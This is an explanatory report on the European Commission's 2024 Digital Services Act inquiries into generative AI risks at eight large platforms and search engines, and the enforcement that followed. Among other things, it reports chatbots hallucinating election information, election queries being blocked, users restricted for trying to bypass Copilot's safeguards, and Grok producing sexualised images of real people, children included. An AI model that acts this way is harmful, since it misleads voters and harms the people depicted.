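# The EU's March 2024 information requests on generative AI risks under the Digital Services Act, and what followed

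## What did the Commission ask in March 2024, and what power did it use?

On 14 March 2024 the European Commission, the executive arm of the European Union, sent formal questions about generative AI to eight online services: the search engines Bing and Google Search, and the platforms Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, YouTube and X. Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio or video in response to a prompt. The Commission asked how the companies running these services were assessing and reducing the technology's risks. Answers about elections were due first because voters in the 27 member states would elect a new European Parliament on 6–9 June.

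The Commission's power to request the information came from the *Digital Services Act* (DSA), which the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union adopted in 2022. The law sets duties for online services, and the strictest apply to the largest services. The Commission has published neither its letters nor the replies, so the public record of the questions consists of a press release and the accounts that journalists and lawyers wrote from it. These sources establish the topics, but not how many questions each company received, how the Commission worded them, or whether a search engine got the same questions as a video app.

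### Which services the law covers, and what they owe

The strict tier consists of "very large online platforms" and "very large online search engines", meaning services with an average of at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. A service enters the tier only when the Commission formally designates it, and the extra duties begin four months after the Commission notifies the provider. The first designations came on 25 April 2023 and covered 17 platforms and two search engines, as Lacourt reported in *DSA* (2023). All eight services in this case were in that first group, so the strict rules had applied to them for less than seven months when the Commission sent its questions.

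The Commission designates a service regardless of the technology it uses. It could ask about Microsoft's chatbot in Bing because Bing was a designated search engine. It had not designated ChatGPT, the best-known generative AI product at the time, so it could not hold ChatGPT to the same duties.

Two articles of the law carry those duties. Under Article 34, a provider must assess the "systemic risks" of its service, which are large-scale harms that arise from how the service works or how people use it. It must do so at least once a year, and also before it launches any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The Parliament and Council sorted the risks into four groups:

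- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights
- harm to civic discourse, elections and public security
- harm connected with gender-based violence, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being

Under Article 35 the provider must then take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks it has found. One of the possible measures it lists concerns deepfakes, although it doesn't use the word. Providers can prominently mark generated or manipulated images, audio and video that resemble real people or events and falsely seem authentic, and can give users a tool to flag such material. Legislators settled that wording before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and it doesn't cover text. If a chatbot tells a voter the wrong polling date in writing, only the general duty to assess and mitigate risks applies.

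The provider writes its own assessment and picks its own measures, so the Commission starts with much less information than the provider. Nils Rauer, a lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Gen-AI risk management under Digital Services Act scrutiny*, pointed out that the Commission depends on providers to disclose what it cannot otherwise see. He added that the Commission may only demand information that serves the legitimate purpose of its inquiry under the DSA.

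### Two forms of request, and what each can cost

Article 67 lets the Commission seek information through a simple request or through a decision that legally obliges the provider to reply. Either way, it must state the legal basis and purpose, specify the information it wants and set a deadline. In a decision, it must also tell the provider of its right to challenge the decision before the EU's Court of Justice. The Commission sends a copy of the request or decision to the national regulators, known as Digital Services Coordinators. A company's lawyers may answer on its behalf, but the company remains responsible if the answer is incomplete, incorrect or misleading.

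The letters of 14 March were simple requests for information. The Decoder, a news site on AI, reported that the Commission could move to a request by decision if the companies did not answer. The Commission took that step against Bing in May.

The difference between a simple request and a request by decision matters most when a company does not reply. The Commission cannot fine a company for ignoring a simple request, only for giving a careless or misleading answer. If it requests the information by decision, it can also fine the company for not replying and add a daily penalty until the information arrives. *Commission compels Microsoft to provide information under the Digital Services Act*, the Commission's announcement of the Bing decision, sets out the caps on penalties for requests by decision. For a provider with a worldwide annual turnover of €100 billion in the preceding financial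 year, the caps are as follows.

| Conduct | Ceiling in the DSA | Amount at €100 billion turnover |
|---|---|---|
| No reply to a simple request | No fine | €0 |
| Incorrect, incomplete or misleading reply to either form | 1% of annual turnover | €1 billion |
| No reply to a request by decision before the deadline | 1% of annual turnover | €1 billion |
| Continued failure to supply what a decision demands | 5% of average daily turnover, for each day | About €13.7 million a day |
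| Breach of the DSA's substantive duties, such as Articles 34 and 35 | 6% of annual turnover | €6 billion |

Article 76 caps the daily penalty for delay at 5% of the "average daily income or worldwide annual turnover". The word "daily" has to apply to both income and turnover, so the cap is 5% of an average day's turnover, not 5% of a whole year's turnover for each day of delay. Article 52, which covers the penalties that national regulators can impose, is clearer and refers to average daily turnover. For a company with an annual turnover of €100 billion, average daily turnover is about €274 million, and 5% of that is €13.7 million. At the maximum 5% rate, 73 days of delay would cost a company of any size as much as the maximum 1% fine.

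These are all maximums. The Commission can fine a provider only if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and it must weigh the gravity, duration and recurrence of the conduct. For fines over bad information, it must also weigh the delay the conduct caused.

The Commission can send a request for information before it opens any case, and a company that receives one is not being accused of anything. If the Commission then suspects a breach, it can open formal proceedings under Article 66. It next sends the provider preliminary findings, which provisionally set out the breach, and the provider can respond. The Commission may accept binding commitments from the company and stop there. Otherwise it can adopt a decision that the company has broken the law, and only then does the 6% ceiling apply. DW, the German broadcaster, described the same sequence when the Commission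 sent requests about the protection of minors in October 2025.

A company's replies to information requests can become part of the basis for formal proceedings against it. The Commission opened such proceedings against the online marketplace AliExpress on the same day that it sent the generative AI requests. According to Pinsent Masons, the Commission had first studied AliExpress's risk assessment report, its transparency report and its replies to earlier requests for information.

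### What the Commission asked on 14 March

The Commission named three risks linked to elections. The first was hallucination, where a generative AI system presents false information as fact. The second was the viral spread of deepfakes, which are AI-made or AI-altered media that falsely appear to show a real person or event. The third was the "automated manipulation of services that can mislead voters", a vague phrase that probably refers to networks of fake or automated accounts. In its election guidance, the Commission treats such networks as manipulation of a service.

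A chatbot's hallucinations come from the company's own product, but a platform may also host, and perhaps recommend, deepfakes made with outside tools. The Commission's questions, in words quoted by Pinsent Masons, "relate to both the dissemination and the creation of generative AI content", so even a service that offered no generative tools had to explain how it handled what its users uploaded.

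Elections were the urgent part of a much wider inquiry. The Commission also requested information on the effects of generative AI on:

- the spread of illegal content
- fundamental rights
- gender-based violence
- the protection of minors
- mental well-being
- personal data
- consumer protection
- intellectual property

Most of this list comes from Article 34, which explicitly lists illegal content, fundamental rights, gender-based violence, minors and mental well-being. It also includes data protection and consumer protection among the fundamental rights at stake. Intellectual property is the exception, and it fits the law most easily as a form of illegal content, since unauthorised use of copyright material can be illegal. It is unclear from the public accounts whether the Commission was asking about infringing output, the material companies had used to train their models, or both.

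The Commission asked for both answers and internal documents on risk assessments and mitigation measures for every topic. The documents were arguably the most valuable part of the request. Providers must publish reports on their risk assessments, but only after an independent audit, and they may remove confidential material first. Internal documents could show whether a company had assessed a generative AI feature before launch, as Article 34 requires for features with a critical impact, or only after it received the Commission's request.

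The stated purpose of the requests was to check compliance. Radel-Cormann, in *European Commission initiates procedures under the DSA* (2024), links them to Articles 34 and 35 and notes that the Commission would decide its next steps after evaluating the replies. The Commission stressed that a request does not prejudge later action.

The better-supported deadline for the election questions is 5 April, which gave the companies 22 days to answer and left about two months before the vote. Pinsent Masons and The Decoder, which both follow the Commission's text closely, give that date, as does the European Business Review. The Assam Tribune's *EU targets Big Tech platforms on GenAI risks ahead of elections* gives 3 April. Answers to the other questions were due on 26 April.

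### Why the Commission used this law

The European Parliament approved the AI Act, a law written specifically for AI, on 13 March, one day before the Commission sent its questions. The Act's provisions on generative AI would not apply until the following year, as ClickOnDetroit noted in *Europe asks Google, Facebook, TikTok and other platforms how they're reducing generative AI risks* (2024). That was too late for the June 2024 election, and in the meantime the EU was relying on the DSA and other existing laws.

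In February, a group of technology companies led by Microsoft had voluntarily pledged at the Munich Security Conference to combat deceptive uses of AI in that year's elections. The European Business Review reported that a Commission representative welcomed the pledge at the 14 March press briefing, but added that Europe had a "toolbox" of binding rules, above all the DSA, that it could use to protect elections. Under the pledge alone, the Commission could not demand internal documents or fine a company whose account of its own work turned out to be wrong.

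Officials particularly feared a high-impact deepfake late in the campaign, when there would be little time to expose it. An investigation that ended in a fine a year or two later would come too late to help, but early questions might help if they led companies to find and fix gaps in their preparations in time. The Commission followed up in April with a stress test of how the platforms would respond to election incidents.

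The DSA was an imperfect substitute for the AI Act. It let the Commission question a company about a generative AI tool inside a designated service and about AI content circulating there, but it gave no general power over the developers of AI models, many of whom ran no designated service.

### The election guidelines of 26 March

"Reasonable, proportionate and effective" is a loose standard, so a company answering the election questions may not have known what the Commission would accept. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024), which also cover search engines, partly clarified this twelve days later. The Commission had consulted on a draft from 8 February to 7 March, and that draft already listed generative AI among the risks to elections. The final text was public at least a week before the first answers were due, under either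 of the two reported deadlines.

Providers do not have to follow the guidelines, but they must still meet the underlying legal duty. According to Lacourt, in *Guidelines for providers of VLOPs and VLOSEs* (2024), a provider that chooses other measures must show the Commission that they work equally well. This puts some pressure on companies to follow the recommendations, or at least to prepare a reasoned alternative.

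The Commission divided its recommendations on generative AI the same way as its requests, with one set for services that people can use to create deceptive content and another for services they can use to spread it. A service can fall under both.

Much of the advice for services that create content concerns the accuracy of answers. Providers should base election information on reliable sources such as electoral authorities, make sure that quotations and references match the originals, and show users the sources behind a text answer where possible. They should warn users that the system can make mistakes. Before release, they should run election-focused red-teaming with outside experts, in which testers deliberately try to make the system misbehave. The Commission also recommends that providers release systems in stages, so that they find problems while there are still few users, and keep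 measuring factual accuracy afterwards. Providers should also filter prompts to block attempts to use the tool for election manipulation.

In its guidelines, the Commission recommends that services that spread content have clear labels on deepfakes that stay attached when another user shares the item, and a way for advertisers to declare AI-generated material. Providers should also adapt their rules to reduce the reach of AI content that misinforms people about the electoral process, such as false depictions of irregularities, and should share information about deceptive items with fact-checkers. The Commission also asks them to limit the amplification of misleading AI content by their recommender systems, the algorithms that choose what each user sees.

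The two sets differ slightly in wording. Creators of content should "have" the listed measures in place, while services that spread it should "consider" theirs. Both sets are limited to measures that are technically feasible.

Much of the plan for deepfakes depends on two steps working together. The tool that generates an image embeds a watermark or other machine-readable mark, and the platform where someone posts the image detects the mark and shows a label. The first step was the weak point in March 2024. The AI Act would require makers of generative tools to mark their output, but that obligation did not yet apply, and the Commission could only recommend that providers of the largest services align their policies with the Act in advance. Those providers could mark the output of their own tools but could not ensure that outside tools did the same, and someone trying to deceive voters would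 have good reason to choose a tool that left no mark.

Companies also had little time, with just over ten weeks between the publication of the guidelines and the first day of voting on 6 June. The Commission recommends that election measures be working at least one to six months before an electoral period begins, depending on the risk.

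## What is publicly known of the platforms' answers?

Neither the Commission nor any of the companies has published a reply to the requests of 14 March 2024. The only direct evidence of what the replies contained is the Commission's remarks about those from Bing and X. The indirect evidence is material that the companies published for other purposes, mostly reports under a voluntary code on disinformation. It shows what a company could have told the Commission, but not necessarily what it actually said.

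### Direct evidence: the binding request to Bing

On 17 May 2024, six weeks after the election answers were due, the Commission sent Microsoft a binding request by decision for information about two features of its Bing search engine. "Copilot in Bing" was a chatbot that answered questions using search results, and "Image Creator by Designer" made pictures from written descriptions. Microsoft had to reply by 27 May, ten days before voting began.

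The European Commission demanded "internal documents and data that were not disclosed in Bing's previous response", which means Microsoft had answered the March request and the Commission found the answer incomplete. Microsoft may have withheld documents, or the documents may not have existed. The Commission may also have wanted more after reading the first reply, although its March questions already covered internal documents on risk assessment and mitigation.

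The Commission also said it suspected that Bing might have broken the DSA in its handling of the three election risks from the March requests. It had not stated such a suspicion in its March letters, though a suspicion is still well short of a preliminary finding.

Some reports say Microsoft never replied to the first request, but the Commission's reference to a "previous response" contradicts them. The mistake may have come from the first version of the Commission's announcement. Kroet noted in *Microsoft urged to answer EU questions on Generative AI* that the Commission had updated its statement to make clear that this was a second round of questions.

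A Microsoft spokesperson told Kroet that the company had been "fully cooperating with the Commission as part of the voluntary request for information". The request was voluntary in the sense that ignoring a simple request carries no fine. Microsoft's account is also compatible with the Commission's, because the company could have answered in good faith and still have sent less than the Commission wanted.

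There is no public record of what Microsoft supplied by 27 May. Four days before that deadline, it published a blog post, *Addressing the deepfake challenge ahead of the European elections* (2024). In it, Microsoft described a security service for political organisations and a hub where election authorities could reach its support teams, and urged parties not to use misleading AI content. These measures do not show how Microsoft had assessed the risks of Copilot.

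Microsoft later stated in its *Report September 2025* (2025) that it had itself rated Bing's residual risk to elections and civic discourse as "Low" in its second and third annual DSA risk assessments. Residual risk is what remains after a company's safeguards. The second assessment was due around August 2024, about three months after the Commission had voiced its suspicion. Microsoft may have argued the same in its reply, but that is a guess.

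### Direct evidence: the follow-up to X

On 8 May 2024, nine days before it issued the Bing decision, the Commission sent X another request for information. The announcement, *Commission requests information from X on decreasing content moderation resources* (2024), mentions X's replies to earlier requests, "which addressed, among others, mitigation measures for risks linked to generative AI". X had therefore told the Commission something on the subject. It was most likely answering the March request, but the Commission did not name that request, and X had been under formal investigation on other matters since December 2023.

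The Commission now asked X about its risk assessment for introducing generative AI tools in the EU. It also wanted more detail on how X had assessed and reduced the effects of such tools on elections, illegal content and fundamental rights. X had until 17 May to answer.

The same letter asked for internal documents on content moderation. X had cut its team of moderators by almost 20% since October 2023 and reduced the number of official EU languages the team covered from 11 to 7. A deepfake recording of a politician is also harder to catch if no moderator speaks the language.

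X received a simple request and Bing a binding one. The Commission did not say this was because Bing's first reply was worse than X's. It already had a case open against X, and it warned X that it could move to a decision if X did not answer.

No comparable public record exists for the other six services. Their answers may have satisfied the Commission, or it may have pursued the matter in private.

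### Indirect evidence: reports written for other readers

The fullest public accounts of the companies' measures are the regular reports that signatories file under the voluntary Code of Practice on Disinformation. Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok filed reports in late March 2024, while the Commission was waiting for answers to its requests, according to Agence Europe's *In response to Commission major digital platforms detail measures to limit disinformation*. They published another set, covering the election, on 24 September, according to Stieffatre's *Code of Practice on Disinformation introduced by Commission proved successful*.

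The Code was less voluntary in practice than on paper. Some evidence comes from the Judiciary Committee of the US House of Representatives, which subpoenaed ten technology companies for their communications with foreign governments. *The Foreign Censorship Threat, Part II* (2026), a report by the committee's Republican majority staff, presents European regulation as a campaign of censorship. Its selection of documents serves that argument, but the emails themselves are still informative.

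The House Judiciary Committee's *Appendix* (2026) includes an exchange among Google employees from June 2023, after the Commission had proposed a subgroup on generative AI under the Code. One employee assumed Google would join because "we don't really have a choice". Another explained that the Code's working groups decided by consensus, but that the Commission could push hard when it disliked the direction.

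The companies thus wrote their Code reports knowing that the Commission would read them closely, and they probably used much of the same material in their replies. But the reports cannot have been a full substitute for the replies, because the Commission had held Microsoft's March report for about seven weeks when it demanded the missing internal documents.

#### Chatbots and election questions

Google stopped its chatbot Gemini from answering many election questions. The Reuters Institute's *How AI chatbots responded to basic questions about the 2024 European elections* reported just before the vote that Google had extended this policy to the EU. Refusing to answer keeps a chatbot from giving voters a false polling date, but it also withholds the correct one. For other answers, Google's *Supporting the Elections for European Parliament in 2024* described a "double-check" feature, which searches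 the web for material that supports what Gemini has written. Gemini was separate from Google Search, the service the Commission had designated, so it is uncertain how much Google was required to say about Gemini in its reply.

Microsoft also blocked some election questions in Copilot, according to the *Code of Practice on Disinformation* report by AI Forensics, a non-profit that audits algorithms. AI Forensics found that the block worked on about half of its test questions, compared with 98% for Gemini.

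Meta had not yet released its AI assistant in the EU, so for Facebook and Instagram the pressing matter was what users uploaded.

#### Image generators

Google and Microsoft used different methods to mark images made by their own tools. Google's *Code of Practice on Disinformation* report for January to June 2024 describes SynthID, which puts an imperceptible watermark into AI-made images and audio. Google was extending SynthID to video and to text from Gemini.

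In a letter to the US senator Mark Warner, Microsoft said that it added "content credentials" to all images from Bing Image Creator, Designer and Copilot. These are records of a file's origin that are stored with the file and follow an industry standard called C2PA. The measure covers one of the two Bing features in the May decision. It helps only if the credentials stay with the image, and a screenshot of the image does not include them.

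In a pilot for the 2024 election cycle, Microsoft also let political campaigns in the EU attach credentials to their own material so that viewers could check that it was genuine.

#### Labels and removal

YouTube required creators to disclose realistic altered or AI-made content, and then labelled the video. Meta's *Code of Practice on Disinformation* report for the same six months describes an "AI info" label, which Meta added when it detected a standard marker in a file or when the user declared that the file was made by AI. Meta could add a more prominent label to items with a high risk of deceiving the public on an important matter. Both systems depend largely on honest uploaders or marked files.

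Greer (2025), TikTok's director of public policy and government relations in Brussels, wrote that TikTok was the first platform to begin implementing content credentials. Greer listed this among the company's work in the second half of 2024, so it is weak evidence of what TikTok could have reported to the Commission in April.

The Code also had a rapid response system for the election, through which fact-checkers and civil society groups could send urgent cases to the platforms. The table compares the published measures and figures. The entry on TikTok's election measures comes from a European Audiovisual Observatory summary, and the figures on Copilot users come from a Microsoft DSA transparency report.

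| Service | Marks and labels on AI content | Removals, restrictions and urgent reports |
|---|---|---|
| Bing | Content credentials on images from its generator | 68 temporary and 20 permanent restrictions on Copilot use in one reporting period, all over attempts to bypass its safeguards |
| Google Search | Watermarks on images and audio from Google's AI tools | No rapid-response notices |
| YouTube | Label shown over 40 million times in the EU from 30 May to 16 June | Over 140 election videos removed by 9 June; six rapid-response notices |
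| Facebook and Instagram | Labels on over 5.7 million items and nearly 6,000 ads on political or social issues | 14 rapid-response reports covering 58 items |
| TikTok | Content credentials, listed for the second half of 2024 | Election "Mission Control Centre" and fact-checking |
| X | No Code report | No Code report |
| Snapchat | No Code report | No Code report |

X, then still called Twitter, left the Code in 2023. The European Digital Media Observatory's review *Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2025) covers the other six services but not X or Snapchat. The gap matters because both had their own chatbots by March 2024, Grok on X and My AI on Snapchat. Grok later became the subject of a separate investigation.

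The removal figures do not count deepfakes separately. YouTube's 140 videos broke various policies, and the 58 items at Meta were content of any kind that outside groups considered urgent.

#### Did anyone measure whether the measures worked?

The companies' figures mostly count activity. Meta reported 5.7 million labels but not the total number of AI-made items users posted, so the share that was labelled is unknown. YouTube counted how often the label appeared on the video player, which doesn't show whether viewers noticed it or became more sceptical.

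Meta published one measure of user behaviour. Of the people in the EU who began to share an item that fact-checkers had rated, 46% on Facebook and 43% on Instagram stopped after seeing a warning. Some people abandon a post without seeing a warning, and Meta did not report how many, so these percentages don't show how many people stopped because of the warning. The warnings also covered fact-checked content in general, so the result may not apply to AI labels.

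Google took the absence of rapid-response notices about Search as a sign that its ordinary channels for flagging content were good enough. The groups entitled to send notices may equally have found little to report or spent their time on social media.

#### The published risk assessments

The risk assessments that the DSA requires companies to publish are closer to the kind of documents the Commission requested, but the first ones are too old to reveal much about the replies. X sent its first assessment to the Commission on 14 September 2023, before Grok launched, and published a redacted version on 27 November 2024, the last day allowed. The Commission had designated all eight services on the same day, so the others' first assessments were due at about the same time. The assessments became public in late 2024 but described risks as the companies had seen them about six months before the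 March 2024 questions.

### Why the replies stay closed

Regulation 1049/2001 gives the public a right to see documents held by EU institutions, with exceptions to protect commercial interests and investigations. In November 2023 Schmalenberger, a Hamburg lawyer, used this right to ask for every information request that the Commission had sent under the DSA so far, but not for the answers (Schmalenberger 2023, *Text of the requests under the DSA*). The Commission registered the application and set itself a deadline of 11 December. He was still asking for an update in the new year, and the website through which he applied now lists the request as refused.

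The Commission set out its reasons for secrecy at length in a different dispute, over X's 2023 risk assessment. It relied on a "general presumption of non-disclosure", which lets an institution refuse a whole category of documents without examining each one. EU courts had accepted such presumptions for merger and State aid files. The Commission argued that DSA investigations are similar because it has comparable powers to gather information, Article 79(4) allows only the parties concerned to see the file, and Article 84 imposes professional secrecy.

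According to the Commission, companies may expect that what they supply "on an obligatory or voluntary basis" will not be made public, except for what appears in its published decisions. By that reasoning, the public cannot see Microsoft's first reply or anything it sent under the binding request. The Commission also feared that companies would cooperate less if their documents could become public.

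The dispute began in September 2023, when a journalist asked for X's report two weeks after the Commission had received it. The Commission refused that November and again in June 2024. The journalist then complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions.

In November 2025, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, rejected the comparison with merger files in her *Recommendation on the European Commission's refusal to give public access*. The DSA requires companies to publish their risk assessments, even during an investigation, so it made little sense to treat such a report as entirely confidential. She told the Commission to examine the report's contents and release as much as possible, including passages that X had blacked out.

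The Commission declined, arguing that it could not judge which parts were commercially sensitive and that the wish to scrutinise a platform's compliance was a private interest. Anjinho disagreed on both points and closed the case on 7 May 2026 with a finding of maladministration. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s refusal to give public access* (2026) also said that because new AI tools were arriving so quickly, timely access to information about platforms' risks mattered more to the public. Anjinho's findings are not legally binding, as MLex's *Refusal of access to X risk report under EU digital law* (2026) pointed out.

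The case concerned X's risk assessment, not the replies to the March requests. Anjinho's main argument was that the law intends risk assessments to become public. The DSA does not require answers to information requests to be published, so the Commission would have a stronger case for withholding them. Her other arguments apply to the replies more easily, above all that the Commission should examine a document before refusing to release it and should weigh the public interest in disclosure.

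The EU's General Court may settle more than the Ombudsman could. In 2024 the Commission added the presumption to its own rules on access to documents, applying it to "documents being part of procedures under the DSA". Two challenges to those rules were pending before the court in November 2025, one from the environmental law group ClientEarth. If the court struck down the presumption, the Commission would have to give specific reasons for withholding each reply.

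## What enforcement followed?

By early December 2026, almost 33 months after the requests, the Commission had not fined any of the eight services over generative AI. Its only provisional finding that touched on AI-made content, against Meta on 3 December 2026, was in a case about financial scams. It was also investigating X over the chatbot Grok. It had not opened formal proceedings against Bing, although it had said publicly in May 2024 that it suspected Bing of a breach.

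### The record for the eight services

The European Commission publishes a list of its main enforcement actions under the DSA, updated on 6 November 2026. The table shows what the Commission did after sending the March questions, and older cases that were still running. It includes two actions missing from the list: a September 2025 request to X about Grok, which IT-Online mentioned in its report on the Grok case, and the December 2026 findings against Meta.

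| Service | Later requests | Formal proceedings | Preliminary findings | Commitments and fines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing | May 2024 (generative AI, binding); Sept 2025 (financial scams) | None | None | None |
| Google Search | Sept 2025 (financial scams); Oct 2025 (minors) | None | None | None |
| YouTube | Oct 2024 (recommender systems); Oct 2025 (minors) | None | None | None |
| Snapchat | Oct 2024 (recommender systems); Oct 2025 (minors) | March 2026 (apparently minors) | None | None |
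| Facebook and Instagram | April and Aug 2024 (election-monitoring tool) | April 2024 (deceptive ads, political content, user complaints, data access); May 2024 (minors) | Oct 2025 (user complaints, data access); April 2026 (apparently minors); July 2026 (addictive design); Dec 2026 (scam ads) | None |
| TikTok | April 2024 (TikTok Lite app); Oct 2024 (recommender systems); Nov 2024 (Romanian election) | Feb 2024 (minors, ads, data access); April 2024 (TikTok Lite); Dec 2024 (elections) | May 2025 (ad archive); Oct 2025 (data access); Feb 2026 (addictive design); July 2026 (minors' accounts); Nov 2026 ("rabbit holes") | Commitments in Aug 2024 (TikTok Lite) and Dec 2025 (ad archive) |
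| X | May 2024 (moderation, generative AI); Jan 2025 (recommender systems, binding); Sept 2025 (Grok) | Dec 2023 (illegal content, design, ads, data access); Jan 2026 (Grok) | July 2024 (design, ads, data access) | €120 million fine in Dec 2025; action plan accepted in July 2026 |

The October 2025 entry for Google Search is probably misplaced, because the Commission's questions about minors that day concerned Google's app store, Google Play.

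The lack of recorded enforcement against Bing, Google Search and YouTube does not prove that the Commission was satisfied with their answers. The list covers only the main actions and omits the Grok request. The Commission also doesn't announce when it stops pursuing a question, and its suspicion about Bing has no public outcome. The next request to Bing on the list came 16 months later, and the European Commission's *Commission requests information under Digital Services Act* (2025) shows that it was about financial scams.

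The Commission expressly based only two actions on what companies said about generative AI in their replies to the March requests: the binding request to Bing and the April 2024 proceedings against Meta. The May 2024 letter to X comes close, since it cited X's earlier answers on generative AI. The Commission later acted on elections at TikTok and on AI at X, and brought ChatGPT into the strict tier, but did not attribute any of this to the March requests. Most other enforcement is unrelated to them. The second case against Meta, for example, concerns the protection of minors, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens formal proceedings against Meta under the Digital Services Act*. MediaPost's *EU Commission Report Finds Instagram, Facebook Violate Digital Services Act* (2026) describes findings about infinite scrolling, autoplay and notifications.

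### Meta: from the March answers to scam advertisements

The Commission opened its first case against Meta on 30 April 2024, four days after the last answers to the March questions were due. It named Meta's replies on generative AI among its grounds, according to the announcement reproduced in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens formal proceedings against Facebook and Instagram*. The Commission had announced only one earlier request to Meta on that subject, the one of 14 March, so it was probably referring to Meta's replies to that request.

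It is much less clear how much those replies mattered. The Commission also relied on Meta's 2023 risk assessment, public reports, its own analysis, and replies about disinformation, data access and Meta's paid ad-free subscription. It suspected Meta of breaching 13 provisions of the DSA, including the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks.

The Commission suspected Meta of breaches involving deceptive advertising, political content, the tools for reporting illegal posts and complaining about Meta's decisions, and researchers' access to data. It also objected that Meta was withdrawing CrowdTangle, a tool for following in real time what was spreading on its platforms, without an adequate replacement before the European elections. The announcement did not list generative AI as a separate suspected breach, but according to the Associated Press' *Facebook and Instagram face European Union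 scrutiny over possible breaches* (2024), officials said that Meta lacked effective moderation of advertisements made with generative AI, including deepfakes.

The European Commission returned to that concern 31 months later in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), issued in the same proceedings. It provisionally concluded that Meta had neither properly assessed nor adequately reduced the risk of scam advertisements. Millions of these advertisements had drawn billions of views in the EU. In the Commission's provisional view, Meta had not sufficiently assessed tactics such as using AI-generated or manipulated content to impersonate public figures and falsely present them as having profited from an investment.

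This is the closest the Commission has come to finding a breach on a subject it raised in March 2024. The subject falls under the questionnaire's part on consumer protection and illegal content, which had the later deadline. The Commission has announced no finding on the urgent part, election deepfakes, or on the suspicions about political content that it cited when it opened the case.

AI is also only one part of the scam findings. The Commission wants Meta to verify advertisers, detect the fake accounts behind large numbers of ads, make reporting easier, train its reviewers and exchange warnings with banks. It did not propose better labels for AI content, which depend largely on uploaders being honest.

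The Commission based the findings partly on Meta's replies to requests for information and partly on complaints that came through the Irish, Czech and Austrian regulators. It did not say which requests it meant, so Meta's replies to the March requests may have contributed, but nothing public shows that they did. Meta can still contest the findings before the Commission decides whether to fine it.

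### TikTok and the Romanian election

The TikTok case is the main enforcement action on elections since the requests. Călin Georgescu, a far-right outsider, unexpectedly came first in the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024 after campaigning largely on TikTok. Romanian authorities then declassified intelligence reports that pointed to foreign interference, and the Constitutional Court annulled the vote on 6 December.

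On 5 December, the Commission ordered TikTok to preserve data about risks to elections, and on 17 December, 23 days after the vote, it opened formal proceedings. According to the European Commission's *Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks* (2024), it is examining whether TikTok's recommender systems were open to coordinated or automated manipulation, and how TikTok handles political advertising and paid political content. On both issues, it is asking whether TikTok took account of the regional and linguistic features of national elections.

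The TikTok case overlaps with the March 2024 question about automated manipulation, but the Commission mentioned neither generative AI nor the March requests when it opened the case. It cited TikTok's replies to requests for information, its internal documents and its risk assessments from 2023 and 2024. By then TikTok had also received requests in October and November about its recommender systems and the Romanian election. TikTok's answers to the March request were probably in the file, but events in Romania are enough to explain the case.

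The election case against TikTok has not produced a public result either. The Commission has issued five sets of preliminary findings against TikTok since it opened the proceedings, and none concerns elections directly. The first two dealt with TikTok's advertisement archive and researchers' access to data. The third was about addictive design (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026). The July 2026 findings concerned the safety of minors' accounts (EUbusiness, *EU charges TikTok with breaching online safety rules for children*, 2026).

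In November 2026 the Commission returned to TikTok's recommender system, which is also at issue in the election case. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* is about the "rabbit hole effect", in which a feed keeps drawing users further into harmful material, whereas the election case is about outsiders manipulating the feed to promote a candidate.

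### Why X's fine was not about generative AI

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million. Cook and Chan (2026), in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, described this as the first penalty under the DSA's rules on online content. The breaches did not concern generative AI, although the Commission had questioned X about it twice in 2024.

The Commission penalised X for deceptive design, a lack of transparency about advertising and insufficient access to data for researchers, as SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026) explains. The deceptive design was the blue checkmark, which had once shown that X had verified an account's owner but which users could now buy. All three findings came from an investigation the Commission opened in December 2023, before the March 2024 requests. None involves the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, which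 was the basis for those requests.

In July 2026 the Commission accepted measures X had proposed to end the infringements, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). X is still asking the EU's General Court to annul the Commission's earlier decision against it, and in September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X's case, Cook and Chan reported.

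### The Grok investigation

In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could give Grok a photo of a real person and tell it to undress them or put them in a sexual pose. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* cites an estimate of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. The second figure is an estimate that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated from a sample.

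On 26 January 2026 the Commission opened a formal investigation into X. Its announcement, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), describes two suspected failures. X may not have properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its platform, including the spread of illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to people's physical and mental well-being. X may also have failed to carry out a separate risk assessment and send it to the Commission before launching Grok features that critically affected its risks.

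The missing assessment could be easier to prove than inadequate safeguards, because whether X sent a report before launch is a matter of record. To decide whether the safeguards were good enough, the Commission has to judge what X could have done. X could still argue that the features had no critical impact, or that Grok was a separate service that did not belong in its assessments.

Vergnolle, who examined the legal and technical ties between X and Grok, rejects the second argument. She argues that Grok, which comes in three variants, is either part of X's service or one of the "related systems" that the law also covers. None of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok. A Commission spokesperson also said that X's reports contained no assessment of it, according to RTÉ. One of the three reports rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

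The Commission had asked X about the same risks in March 2024 and requested its risk assessment for generative AI tools that May. It opened the Grok case 20 months after that, and did not publicly connect the case to the earlier requests. An assessment from spring 2024 could not have covered the image-editing features X added later, but if X had no assessment to send at the time, the Commission had an early warning.

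Formal proceedings give the Commission far more leverage than the March letter, which X could have ignored without being fined. The Commission can now order interim measures if X does not make meaningful changes. It can also interview people and inspect premises, so it need not rely on X's written account. Mann (2026) notes in *EC probes Grok, X* that national regulators lose their power to act on the same suspected breaches once the Commission opens a case. Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, is assisting because X has its EU base in Ireland.

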